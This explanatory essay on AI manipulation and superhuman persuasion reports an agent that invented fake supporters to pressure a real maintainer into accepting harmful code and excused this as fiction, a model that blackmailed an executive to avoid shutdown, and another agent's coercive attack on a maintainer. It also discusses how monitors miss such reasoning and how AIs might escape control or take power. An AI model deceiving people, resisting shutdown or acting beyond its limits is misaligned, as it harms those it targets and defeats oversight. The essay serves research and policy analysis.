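The pension provider built its third system to move customers' money, and Google gave Gemini a hidden goal of changing people's minds. Mythos 5 had neither kind of goal, and the maintainer's approval mattered only because it might bring the agent closer to the data.

Almost any task can give an agent a reason to influence someone. A coding agent may need a reviewer's approval, and an agent that books travel may need a clerk to waive a rule. So a developer can't prevent this kind of manipulation just by never rewarding a model for persuasion. If deceiving a reviewer sometimes helps an agent finish a task, training that rewards finished tasks favours deception unless something else in the training penalises it.

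AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to the agent's behaviour. Mistakes in the set-up of some runs led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and a nearly impossible task may push a model towards forbidden solutions. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

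### Telling the model that the maintainer was real

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting that mistake would stop the attack. It is the technical report behind *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026).

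On a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The team took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the harmful change and replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the real internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so the model could not harm anyone.

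With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, just as it had with none. The team also asked it directly about the maintainer at the same point in the task. Once it had about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. The model could therefore give the right answer when asked about the attack and still carry it out.

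A direct order had much more effect. When the team added a section telling the agent not to attack these people, the agent continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying for an explicit order, but the result suggests that a developer would do better to state a limit than to rely on the model to infer one from the facts. The order named particular accounts, so the experiment does not show whether a general rule against deceiving people would work as well.

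The replays began after the agent had committed to the attack, and the edited summary still contained its earlier plans. They therefore tested only whether Mythos 5 would stop the attack, and left open whether it would have started one.

Other models showed the same mismatch. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

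### Reasoning that excused the attack

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave poor reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid. The most common was that an AI ran the project, because it contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that a legitimate exercise would never direct an agent at a real stranger, which assumes that the exercise had directed Mythos 5 at the maintainer.

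Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as the attack went on, although it was not finding evidence for it. A second model reviewed what the agent had seen in 25 runs. It judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the conclusions depended on what would let the agent finish its task. They suggest that training may have rewarded such conclusions whenever they led to success, whether or not they were true. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

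An invented calculation shows why this would weaken a safeguard. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its score is above zero, where

score = *p* − *q* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action leads to the data, *q* is the probability the agent gives to its target being a real person, and *c* is the penalty training attaches to harming a real person. Let *p* be 0.05 and *c* be 1. If the agent fairly estimates *q* at 0.9, the score is −0.85 and it leaves the maintainer alone. If it reasons its way to a *q* of 0.01, the score is +0.04 and it goes ahead. With *c* at 4, the score would still be positive, at +0.01. A stronger aversion to harm therefore achieves little if the agent can convince itself that *q* is low enough.

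The real transcripts were less orderly. Depending on the model, the agent reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which it attacked. In the rest, its written reasoning contained no moral qualms to explain away.

Motivated reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Companies use other models to read an agent's reasoning and flag signs of harm, but an agent that describes its target as fictional looks harmless. Anthropic concluded that this would probably have caused its monitor to miss Mythos 5's conduct in a separate, similar incident. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained had likewise justified harmful advice as for the user's good. A monitor that checked actions instead could detect one agent opening several accounts, whatever reason the agent gave.

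### Whether newer models behave better

The AISI team built 100 fictional hacking exercises to test whether models would start such an attack. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target, and the team recorded how often a model went on to attack outsiders. They counted several stages of an attack, including creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver harmful code.

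Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60 per cent of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, the figure was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's later models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

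GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning correctly described the responses it was getting as fabricated. It might be more careful with people it took to be real, although Mythos 5's replays give little reason to rely on that.

A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account. The other models' reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If only practical obstacles hold a model back, it is likely to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and a superintelligent model would meet few such obstacles.

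### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic had already seen models put pressure on people in experiments it published in 2025. The models acted as an email assistant at an invented company and read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs of one version of the experiment.

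The researchers wrote the emails, put the secret where the model would find it and left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The 96 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The experiment does show that the models could identify a person's weak point and use it without being told to. Such a threat is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the executive would know what the assistant was doing.

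In one variant, Claude Opus 4 stated whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs it thought were real and 6.5 per cent of those it thought were a test. This supports AISI's worry that good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to ordinary use. Mythos 5's excuses suggest that some models may also treat a fictional setting as permission to behave badly, so suspecting a simulation can make bad behaviour either less or more likely.

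### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. According to Anthropic, the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision. It applied pressure by attacking his reputation, whereas Mythos 5 had used invented supporters.

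A person had shaped this situation, although no researcher had designed it. The agent's anonymous operator later said that they had set it up to contribute to scientific software with little supervision, and had not told it to write the attack. They had also given it a personality file with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. By this account, the agent chose the target and the method itself, but its combative manner came from the operator. Outsiders can do little to check how much the operator left out.

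The three cases differ in how much of the situation people set up. The blackmail researchers created the threat, the secret and the lack of alternatives. AISI gave its agents a hard task and unusual freedom, but did not intend them to interact with outsiders. The third agent encountered a matplotlib maintainer in ordinary use, which makes its case the most realistic, but it is a single episode that was not rerun under controlled conditions.

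### Whether Mythos 5 manipulated the maintainer

Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer contradicted its actions, so it is hard to say that it had a settled intent. Its conduct still meets the test for intent that Carroll and colleagues propose, which is whether a system adapts to keep its influence. Mythos 5 edited its posts when someone challenged them and considered a new identity.

The fake accounts were also deceptive. When several people ask for a change, a maintainer has some reason to think it useful. Here, the agent that had written the change made all the requests, so the apparent agreement was no evidence that the change was useful.

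An agent can deceive a person even if it takes them for a fictional character and treats the exchange as a game. A trainee negotiator who lies to a stranger, thinking the stranger is an actor hired for the course, has still misled the stranger. The mistake would matter in deciding how much to blame the agent, but it matters less to the person deceived. The replays also weaken the excuse that the agent thought the person was fictional, because Mythos 5 continued in situations where it answered that the maintainer was real.

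The maintainer refused, so the attempt caused no known outcome harm. The agent still caused process harm by using invented supporters to seek the maintainer's approval. A count of successful attacks would not include that harm.

### What the test conditions leave uncertain

AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are in other conditions. It is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. The open internet, the missing filters and the errors in the task probably all made the behaviour more likely. Hacking exercises also reward breaking into systems, and a model may take a similarly adversarial approach to the people it deals with. None of the replays tested an agent with a less adversarial task, such as arranging a meeting.

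According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety filters built into its general model, Fable 5. AISI says, however, that the exact configuration it tested is not commercially available.

The team's evidence about the model's reasoning is also limited, because it comes only from what the model wrote. The finding that clarifications did not stop the attack is more reliable because it is based on what the agent did.

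AISI is now restricting internet access in its tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. These controls don't depend on the model's good behaviour, so they should remain useful with more capable models, as long as the agent cannot get round them. They are harder to apply to an agent whose job is to write to people, because it needs access to the people it might deceive, and a monitor would have to distinguish an honest request for approval from a manipulative one.

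## The forecast of superhuman persuasion

Mythos 5 did not persuade the software maintainer, but a system with much better social skills might have. Some researchers expect AGI or ASI to influence people more effectively than any human can. This forecast is older than today's chatbots and is still based more on argument than on measurement.

### From the AI box to Altman's prediction

In the early 2000s, some people who discussed AI risk online thought they could contain a dangerous AI by letting it communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper, who could always refuse to release it. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenged two of them to a role-play that became known as the AI-box experiment. He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky had offered to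 pay them for holding out, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules, which banned real bribes and threats. The AI player won only if the gatekeeper knowingly released the AI, and the gatekeeper had to keep talking for the full two hours. The players published the rules, their names and the results, but agreed not to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. According to *AI-box experiment*, he won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

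Three wins in five games, with no transcripts, are weak evidence. The gatekeepers were curious volunteers who lost nothing real by giving in, and an actual guard could end the conversation. But Yudkowsky, a human using only text, persuaded people who had expected to refuse. Others have since repeated the game. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports winning as the AI and says this is much easier than most people assume.

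In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. He thought an AI with this superpower could recruit human helpers, talk its gatekeepers into releasing it, and persuade governments and companies to adopt its plans.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes tried to describe what such an ability would look like. In the strongest case, a person knows that an AI may lie and can fake videos, and talks to it for as long as they like. They then have an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. In one weaker case, a companion bot influences someone's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. In another, an assistant bot earns trust by being right about things the person can check, and then filters their news.

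Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that the strongest case would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30 per cent chance for each weaker case, but called the numbers "very made-up". In an October 2023 post quoted by Tadepalli, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

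### Linch's case for Forethought

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives a recent version of the argument. It uses rough tiers of human ability.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person |
| Median professional | A salesperson making a sale, or a diplomat in a negotiation |
| Peak human | Bill Clinton talking politics in person, or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy |
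| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions |

Linch places AI between the professional and peak tiers in laboratory conversations, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that it beat experts. In the wider world, Linch places it lower, between the median human and the median professional. An AI would reach the top tier if it were, for example, a substantially better politician than Clinton. It would not need hypnosis or a sentence that takes over anyone who reads it.

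Linch gives three reasons why the step from today's systems to that tier matters. Superhuman persuasion would be a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take power from people. It could also spread false beliefs just when societies had to make difficult decisions about AI, or lock in preferences that people would have rejected after better reflection. In an October article for Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Linch suggests that the most plausible threats combine slow and fast persuasion. An AI would spend months gaining the trust of a company's leaders or a military commander, then use that trust to win one decision.

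By December, Linch thought it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could fully automate AI research, which counts against the order Altman predicted. A later arrival would not be reassuring, because people would have less time to learn from weaker persuaders before meeting much more capable ones.

### Rehearsing on simulated people

Today's chatbots mostly write a reply and send it. A more capable system could first test thousands of replies on a simulation of the listener. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary in a similar way, against a model of human players. Current models of human choice can already rank messages for groups.

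How much rehearsal helps depends on how good the simulation is. If the true effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve, the average gain from sending the reply with the best forecast, rather than a random one, is

gain = *r* × *σ* × *m*(*n*)

where *σ* is the spread of the true effects, *r* is the correlation between forecast and true effects, and *m*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. Suppose *σ* is 2 points and *r* is 0.2. Choosing among 12 replies, for which *m* is 1.63, gains 0.65 points. Choosing among a million, for which *m* is 4.86, gains 1.9 points. A system that considered only 12 replies but raised *r* to 0.6 would gain just as much.

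Computing power alone therefore adds little, and an AI would need a much better model of the individual to rehearse persuasion at a superhuman level. Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing among at least 12 drafts made leading models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, and Chiron has not been shown to predict individuals better than general models on entirely new questions. The idea that an AI could rehearse a relationship lasting months is an extrapolation, since no published model has been shown to simulate one person for that long.

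### Relationships lasting years

Barnes argues that a shortage of personal attention limits persuasion today. A canvasser has a few minutes with each voter, while a spouse has decades. An AI companion could spend as much time with each of millions of people as a spouse does, so it could have a large effect on society without being more persuasive than a charismatic human.

An AI could maintain its influence on someone without changing their mind permanently, as long as the person came back before the effect wore off. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 8 points and 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. If every monthly conversation added another 8 points, the total shift would approach 8 / (1 − 0.4) = 13.3 points. More frequent conversations could raise it further.

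But nobody has shown that the effects add up in this way. People may grow bored with an argument or begin to suspect the motive behind it. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks and Velez and colleagues for eight, and both found small effects. These trials are evidence against quick change, but we can learn little from them about how a companion might influence someone who has confided in it since childhood.

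The training data would not be expensive for companies to collect. Barnes calculates that $100 million could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, after which they would report their opinions. Training for lasting influence would also require data on whether a conversation changed how someone acted a year later, which takes much longer to collect.

### Many copies that seem independent

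*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to distrust a loyal adviser. The AI first raises the subject directly with the politician. An AI-written think tank report then criticises the adviser's record, and AI-generated letters that appear to come from voters complain about the same issue. The chief of staff, who also relies on AI, mentions that the adviser has been absent. The politician sees many sources agreeing, though most of the evidence comes from the AI.

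Suppose the politician starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that an adviser is disloyal, and each source is twice as likely to criticise a disloyal adviser as a loyal one. Criticism from six independent sources would multiply the odds of disloyalty by 2⁶ = 64 and raise the suspicion to 88 per cent. If all six repeated one source, the odds should only double, giving 18 per cent. A politician who didn't know this could count the same evidence six times and be badly wrong, even after reasoning correctly from each message.

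Mythos 5 tried to fake agreement by inventing supporters for its code, but the tactic failed. Tadepalli reports that some foreign propaganda operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. Fake agreement has so far been mostly crude and ignored. AI copies that remember what each has told a particular person, and keep their stories consistent for months, are still a forecast. *Powerful misaligned AIs* suggests that governments could make this coordination harder by not giving all their AI systems one large shared memory.

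### Control over what a person reads

An assistant that summarises someone's news and email can influence that person by leaving things out, without saying anything false. This can work even on a careful reader. Linch cites game-theoretic research on the problem. The best-known result in that research comes from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

In their example, a judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of defendants, half of whom are guilty. The judge therefore convicts everyone flagged, despite knowing how the test works and that only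 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

By the same mathematics, the prosecutor can win convictions against at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of defendants if the judge reasons correctly and knows the test. If the judge required 90 per cent certainty, the limit would be 0.3/0.9, or 33 per cent. A more intelligent prosecutor could not exceed these limits. An AI could exceed such limits only if people misjudged how it selected the evidence. They usually would, because an assistant's users rarely see what it left out.

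Experiments on X showed that reordering a feed can slightly shift people's political feelings. AI also increasingly filters what officials read. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs*, the US defence secretary announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and many government staff use assistants to summarise bills. No study has tested what would happen if one assistant filtered nearly everything a person read.

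### Changing what people think others believe

Suppose ten generals dislike the president, but none will join a coup unless at least six others do. If each expects the rest to stay loyal, there is no coup. If an AI separately convinces each of them, falsely, that the others have joined, all ten may join and make the claim true, even though the AI has not changed anyone's opinion of the president.

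Linch calls this reshaping expectations and cites Naunihal Singh's research on coups. Coup plotters try to make their success look like an established fact. In a bank run, people likewise withdraw their savings because they expect others to. Humans have shaped expectations this way throughout history, so the mechanism is real. AI could also send every general a private, tailored message at the same moment, but whether it could do this without the generals comparing their messages is speculation.

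### Honest persuasion that still moves power

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could be superhuman at persuasion without using tricks, because the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both sides and show them true evidence that it does. Binder compares such a persuader to a trader in financial markets, who profits by connecting buyers and sellers and leaves both better off.

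Suppose the pension provider's AI found Irene a fund that was cheaper to run, so that she would pay £280 a year instead of £300 and the provider would still earn more. She would have good reason to accept. An AI that could find such bargains for millions of people would be extremely influential without manipulating anyone. It could also choose the honest bargains that gave it more control, such as access to more accounts, so that its power grew while each customer gained. A test for manipulative techniques would find nothing wrong, so honesty alone does not resolve Linch's worry about takeover.

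### Diminishing returns

Persuasiveness has so far risen slowly as models have improved. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 26,000 Americans read arguments by 24 models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their advantage seemed to come mainly from staying coherent and on topic, which leading models already do. The same researchers found that each tenfold increase in computing power made models about 1.6 points more persuasive in conversation. At that rate, raising an effect from 10 points to 20 would take about 1.8 million times as much computing power.

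Linch accepts much of this. Laboratory results show no jump in persuasiveness between GPT-4o and the models of early 2026, though models became far better at programming and hacking. Linch sees about a 30 per cent chance that the most persuasive model ever released to the public is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Linch suggests that training on human approval made the models of 2024 unusually persuasive, and that later methods, which often reward answers a computer can check, added little. If that is right, progress has been slow because developers stopped focusing on methods that make models more persuasive, and it could speed up if one of them started again. The small gains from training leading models to persuade are evidence against a rapid rise. But that training covered only single conversations, and neither it nor the scaling results tested a system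 that works through relationships or a person's whole supply of news.

### Whether evolution left room for improvement

In *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that evolution has long selected for persuasiveness in humans, because people who persuaded others had more children, but has not done the same for mathematical ability. The contributor therefore expects AI to surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion, and considers the slow progress in persuasion since GPT-4o consistent with this.

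*Levels of superpersuasion* argues that most people spend no more than about 1 per cent of their time becoming more persuasive, whereas a model has expert-level training in almost everything. It also argues that people often persuade by giving something in return, such as friendship, a job or status, which an AI cannot supply with words alone. This difficulty would shrink as companies and governments gave AI systems money to spend and decisions to make.

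### Chaos as a limit on predicting a brain

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. If the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days, then

useful days = *d* × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

With *d* equal to one day, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days of useful forecast, and a million times more precisely adds twenty. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence. If brains are chaotic in this way, no system could reliably predict what Irene will think next spring, however much it knew about her today.

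Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. Researchers don't yet know whether a whole brain magnifies small differences in neural activity into different decisions. Some human behaviour is clearly predictable, such as Irene's habit of opening her pension app after markets fall.

A manipulator that can keep correcting its course also does not need long forecasts. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after a dozen bounces, but a skilled player keeps it in play by responding to each one. An assistant that talks to Irene every evening has to predict her behaviour only until the next evening. Chaos would therefore hinder a daily companion much less than a plan that had to work for years without further contact, or a message that had to succeed the first time. People can also add unpredictability deliberately. If a regulator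 chose its inspection dates with a random number generator, even a superintelligence could not know which day to prepare for.

### Mercier's evidence that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that gullibility could not have survived evolution. If listeners had regularly believed messages that harmed them, they would have done better to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. People therefore check what they hear against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When they are unsure, they tend to keep their existing view.

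Mercier's evidence includes field experiments in which American election campaigns barely changed votes, and historical research suggesting that Nazi propaganda worked mainly where people were already antisemitic. False rumours do spread, but mostly when people risk nothing by believing them. For example, many people said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring, but only one went there with a gun, while others left bad reviews online.

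Barnes, who takes the threat of AI persuasion seriously, reaches a similar conclusion about short conversations with untrusted strangers. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to control minds, with little success. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. AI's effects faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which also fits Mercier's account, since people had little reason to keep a view about a policy that did not affect them.

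This evidence is strong against the idea that a single sentence could persuade anyone of anything, but weaker against the idea that a trusted adviser could manipulate someone. The politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs* once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Mercier's vigilant listener should give the AI's advice more weight after that. An AI with an excellent record would pass the listener's check on competence honestly, and could then mislead the politician on the one question where their interests differed.

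Mercier could reply that people have always faced this problem with doctors, ministers and spouses, and have learned to ask what an adviser stands to gain. That question helps when the motive is visible, but an AI's motive may not be visible even to its developer.

### Rival advisers

If one AI tries to mislead a person, another could expose it. The second AI needs to find only one flaw in the deception, and people can often verify a flaw that they could not have found themselves. Companies would also gain from showing that a rival's AI had deceived someone. If this worked, better AI would help protect people from manipulation as well as help manipulate them.

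*Powerful misaligned AIs* raises several problems. The second AI has to see the claim, have some reason to contradict it, and reach a user who is willing to listen. The two AIs might collude, even if their goals differ. A user who sees two trusted advisers disagree might side with one, stop trusting both, or treat the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. Users who checked everything would work more slowly than competitors who didn't.

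The experiments support part of each side's argument. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, which shows that a truthful AI can correct false beliefs, but they can also talk people into believing such theories. A rival adviser could also fail as Williams and colleagues' filter did, by catching open lies but missing gentle discouragement. Researchers have not yet tested what happens when people with something to lose take advice from both a deceptive AI and an honest one of equal skill.

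### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their societies without being persuaded of anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people because they need people's work and money. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people who are unhappy can strike, leave or refuse orders. As AI does more of this work, such refusals harm institutions less, and institutions can more easily ignore what people want, even if people can still vote.

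Culture may change in a similar way. Until recently, stories, jokes and political ideas could spread only through human minds, and those that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, select and summarise most of what people read, an idea can spread because it suits those systems or scores well on the measures their owners use. The changes can reinforce one another, for example when companies that rely on AI lobby for laws that encourage more of it.

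People could stop forming their own opinions without any AI deceiving them. Suppose Irene's AI assistant spends its first year summarising letters from her pension provider. Later it answers them, and the provider's own AI reads the answers. Customers' assistants write complaints, and the regulator uses AI to sort them. Each step saves time. After ten years, no person involved can explain why Irene's money is where it is, and she no longer has an opinion about it.

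Some of the conditions already exist. According to analyses cited in Linch's article for Forethought, AI wrote most of the text of three of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In April 2026, 28 per cent of leading technology publications on the newsletter platform Substack had articles written entirely by AI. These figures come from software that detects AI writing. They show that AI produces culture, but they don't measure whether culture has drifted away from what people value.

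Barnes describes a related process that people direct. Ideologies that retain their members tend to grow, and AI tutors and companions could make them much better at retaining members. If AI raised the share of each generation that keeps its parents' ideology from 70 to 95 per cent, the share of families still holding it after five generations would rise from 17 to 77 per cent. Societies could split into groups that hear only their own AI and cannot learn from one another.

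The main objection to the gradual account is that people adopt AI because it helps them and can stop using it if it no longer does. They could also use it to watch their institutions more closely than they can now. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where one person can easily change course, as Irene could by ringing an adviser, and stronger where everyone would have to change together. A ministry that insisted on human judgement would fall behind ministries that didn't, and its officials might no longer have the skills to do the work themselves.

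### Observations that would favour each side

| What to observe | Result favouring the forecast | Result favouring the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| New models against the same human experts | A sudden rise, as happened with hacking | Effects close to those of 2026 |
| Trials lasting a year or more | Effects that build up with each conversation | Effects that level off or fade |
| Sales, marketing and fraud | AI beats professionals, and specialised tools spread as fast as they did in programming | AI stays behind professionals |
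| A deceptive and an honest adviser of equal skill | People follow the deceptive one about as often | People usually follow the honest one |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Agents often deceive people, and succeed | Agents mostly attack software instead |

Only two rows have evidence from outside the laboratory, and in both it favours the sceptics. As of March 2026, sales emails written by AI still did worse than those written by people, and Linch notes that AI agents hack by deceiving people much less often than by attacking software. These records could miss a skilled persuader working in secret, but Linch thinks that very unlikely as of mid-2026, because large covert operations usually leave traces.

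To look for gradual disempowerment, researchers could instead record how often officials overrule an AI's recommendations, and whether an institution changes course when the people it serves object. If officials overruled the AI less often over time, the AI might have improved, or the officials might have stopped checking its recommendations. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by giving officials some recommendations that contain deliberate errors.

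## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies regardless of how capable a system is, so it would cover a superintelligence as well as a simple scam bot. The original proposal for the main provision mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

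The most detailed official reading of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) binds both the companies that provide an AI system and the organisations that use it. To prove a breach, an authority must show a forbidden technique, a material distortion of someone's behaviour and significant harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

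Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing images too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or a person's situation. A technique can count as manipulative even if the person notices the influence but cannot resist it, so on this point the law is closer to Klenk than to philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

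A technique materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Authorities usually judge this by the effect on the average person in the targeted group, but they may consider a specific individual when the manipulation is closely tailored. The European Commission also draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. If Irene's pension provider operated in the EU, it could not defend its midnight stories just by showing that they were true.

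The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. An authority considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Irene loses £900 a year, and 100,000 customers like her would together lose £90 million a year. But the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be significant. The Act sets no figure for this, so the case could depend on whether £900 a year is a significant loss for someone with £100,000 saved.

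Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Examples in the guidelines include a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. An authority does not have to show that the AI used one of the listed techniques or appreciably impaired the person's ability to decide, but it must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here because anyone can experience it, and Irene's anxiety about falling markets probably would not count for the same reason. Exploiting either could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

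### Intent and penalties

According to the European Commission, an AI system can breach the ban by using manipulative techniques that nobody intended it to learn, for example from training on human feedback. The Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, but the Act also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever their objective.

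Incidental manipulative behaviour is exempt as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. In practice, much would depend on what the provider could have foreseen and what it did about it, which is closer to a test of negligence than of intent. The Court of Justice could still read "purposefully" more strictly. The guidelines recommend reading the bans in Article 5 narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

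Those fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

### A feed, a chatbot and an agent

The table applies the elements of Article 5(1)(a) to a feed that shifts tastes, a sycophantic chatbot and an agent that invents supporters.

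| Element | Feed | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | Probably not, if users understand and control the ranking | Possibly, if it has learned to win approval by misleading people | Yes, deception |
| Material distortion | Hard to show from small average shifts | Plausible for some users | Yes, if the false support could sway the decision |
| Significant harm | Rarely | In serious cases, such as self-harm | Yes, if harmful code would probably reach users |
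| Likely result | Not banned | Banned only in serious cases | Banned, if the Act applies to that use |

The European Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have controls. A recommender that had learned to change people's tastes to increase its own reward, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, would be closer to a banned technique. But an authority would have to show significant harm, and coming to prefer different videos is not normally harmful. The case would be stronger against an addictive feed for children, because the Commission's guidelines list anxiety, lost sleep and impaired development among the harms that such designs can cause. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their recommenders, without anyone having to identify a victim.

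Most flattery from chatbots would fall outside the ban because it does not cause significant harm. Making someone slightly less willing to apologise, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, would hardly count. The companion app's hint that it had one more thing to say is a clearer case of manipulation, but keeping someone talking for another minute and a half is not significant harm either. Emotional dependence that led to suicidal behaviour would be significant harm.

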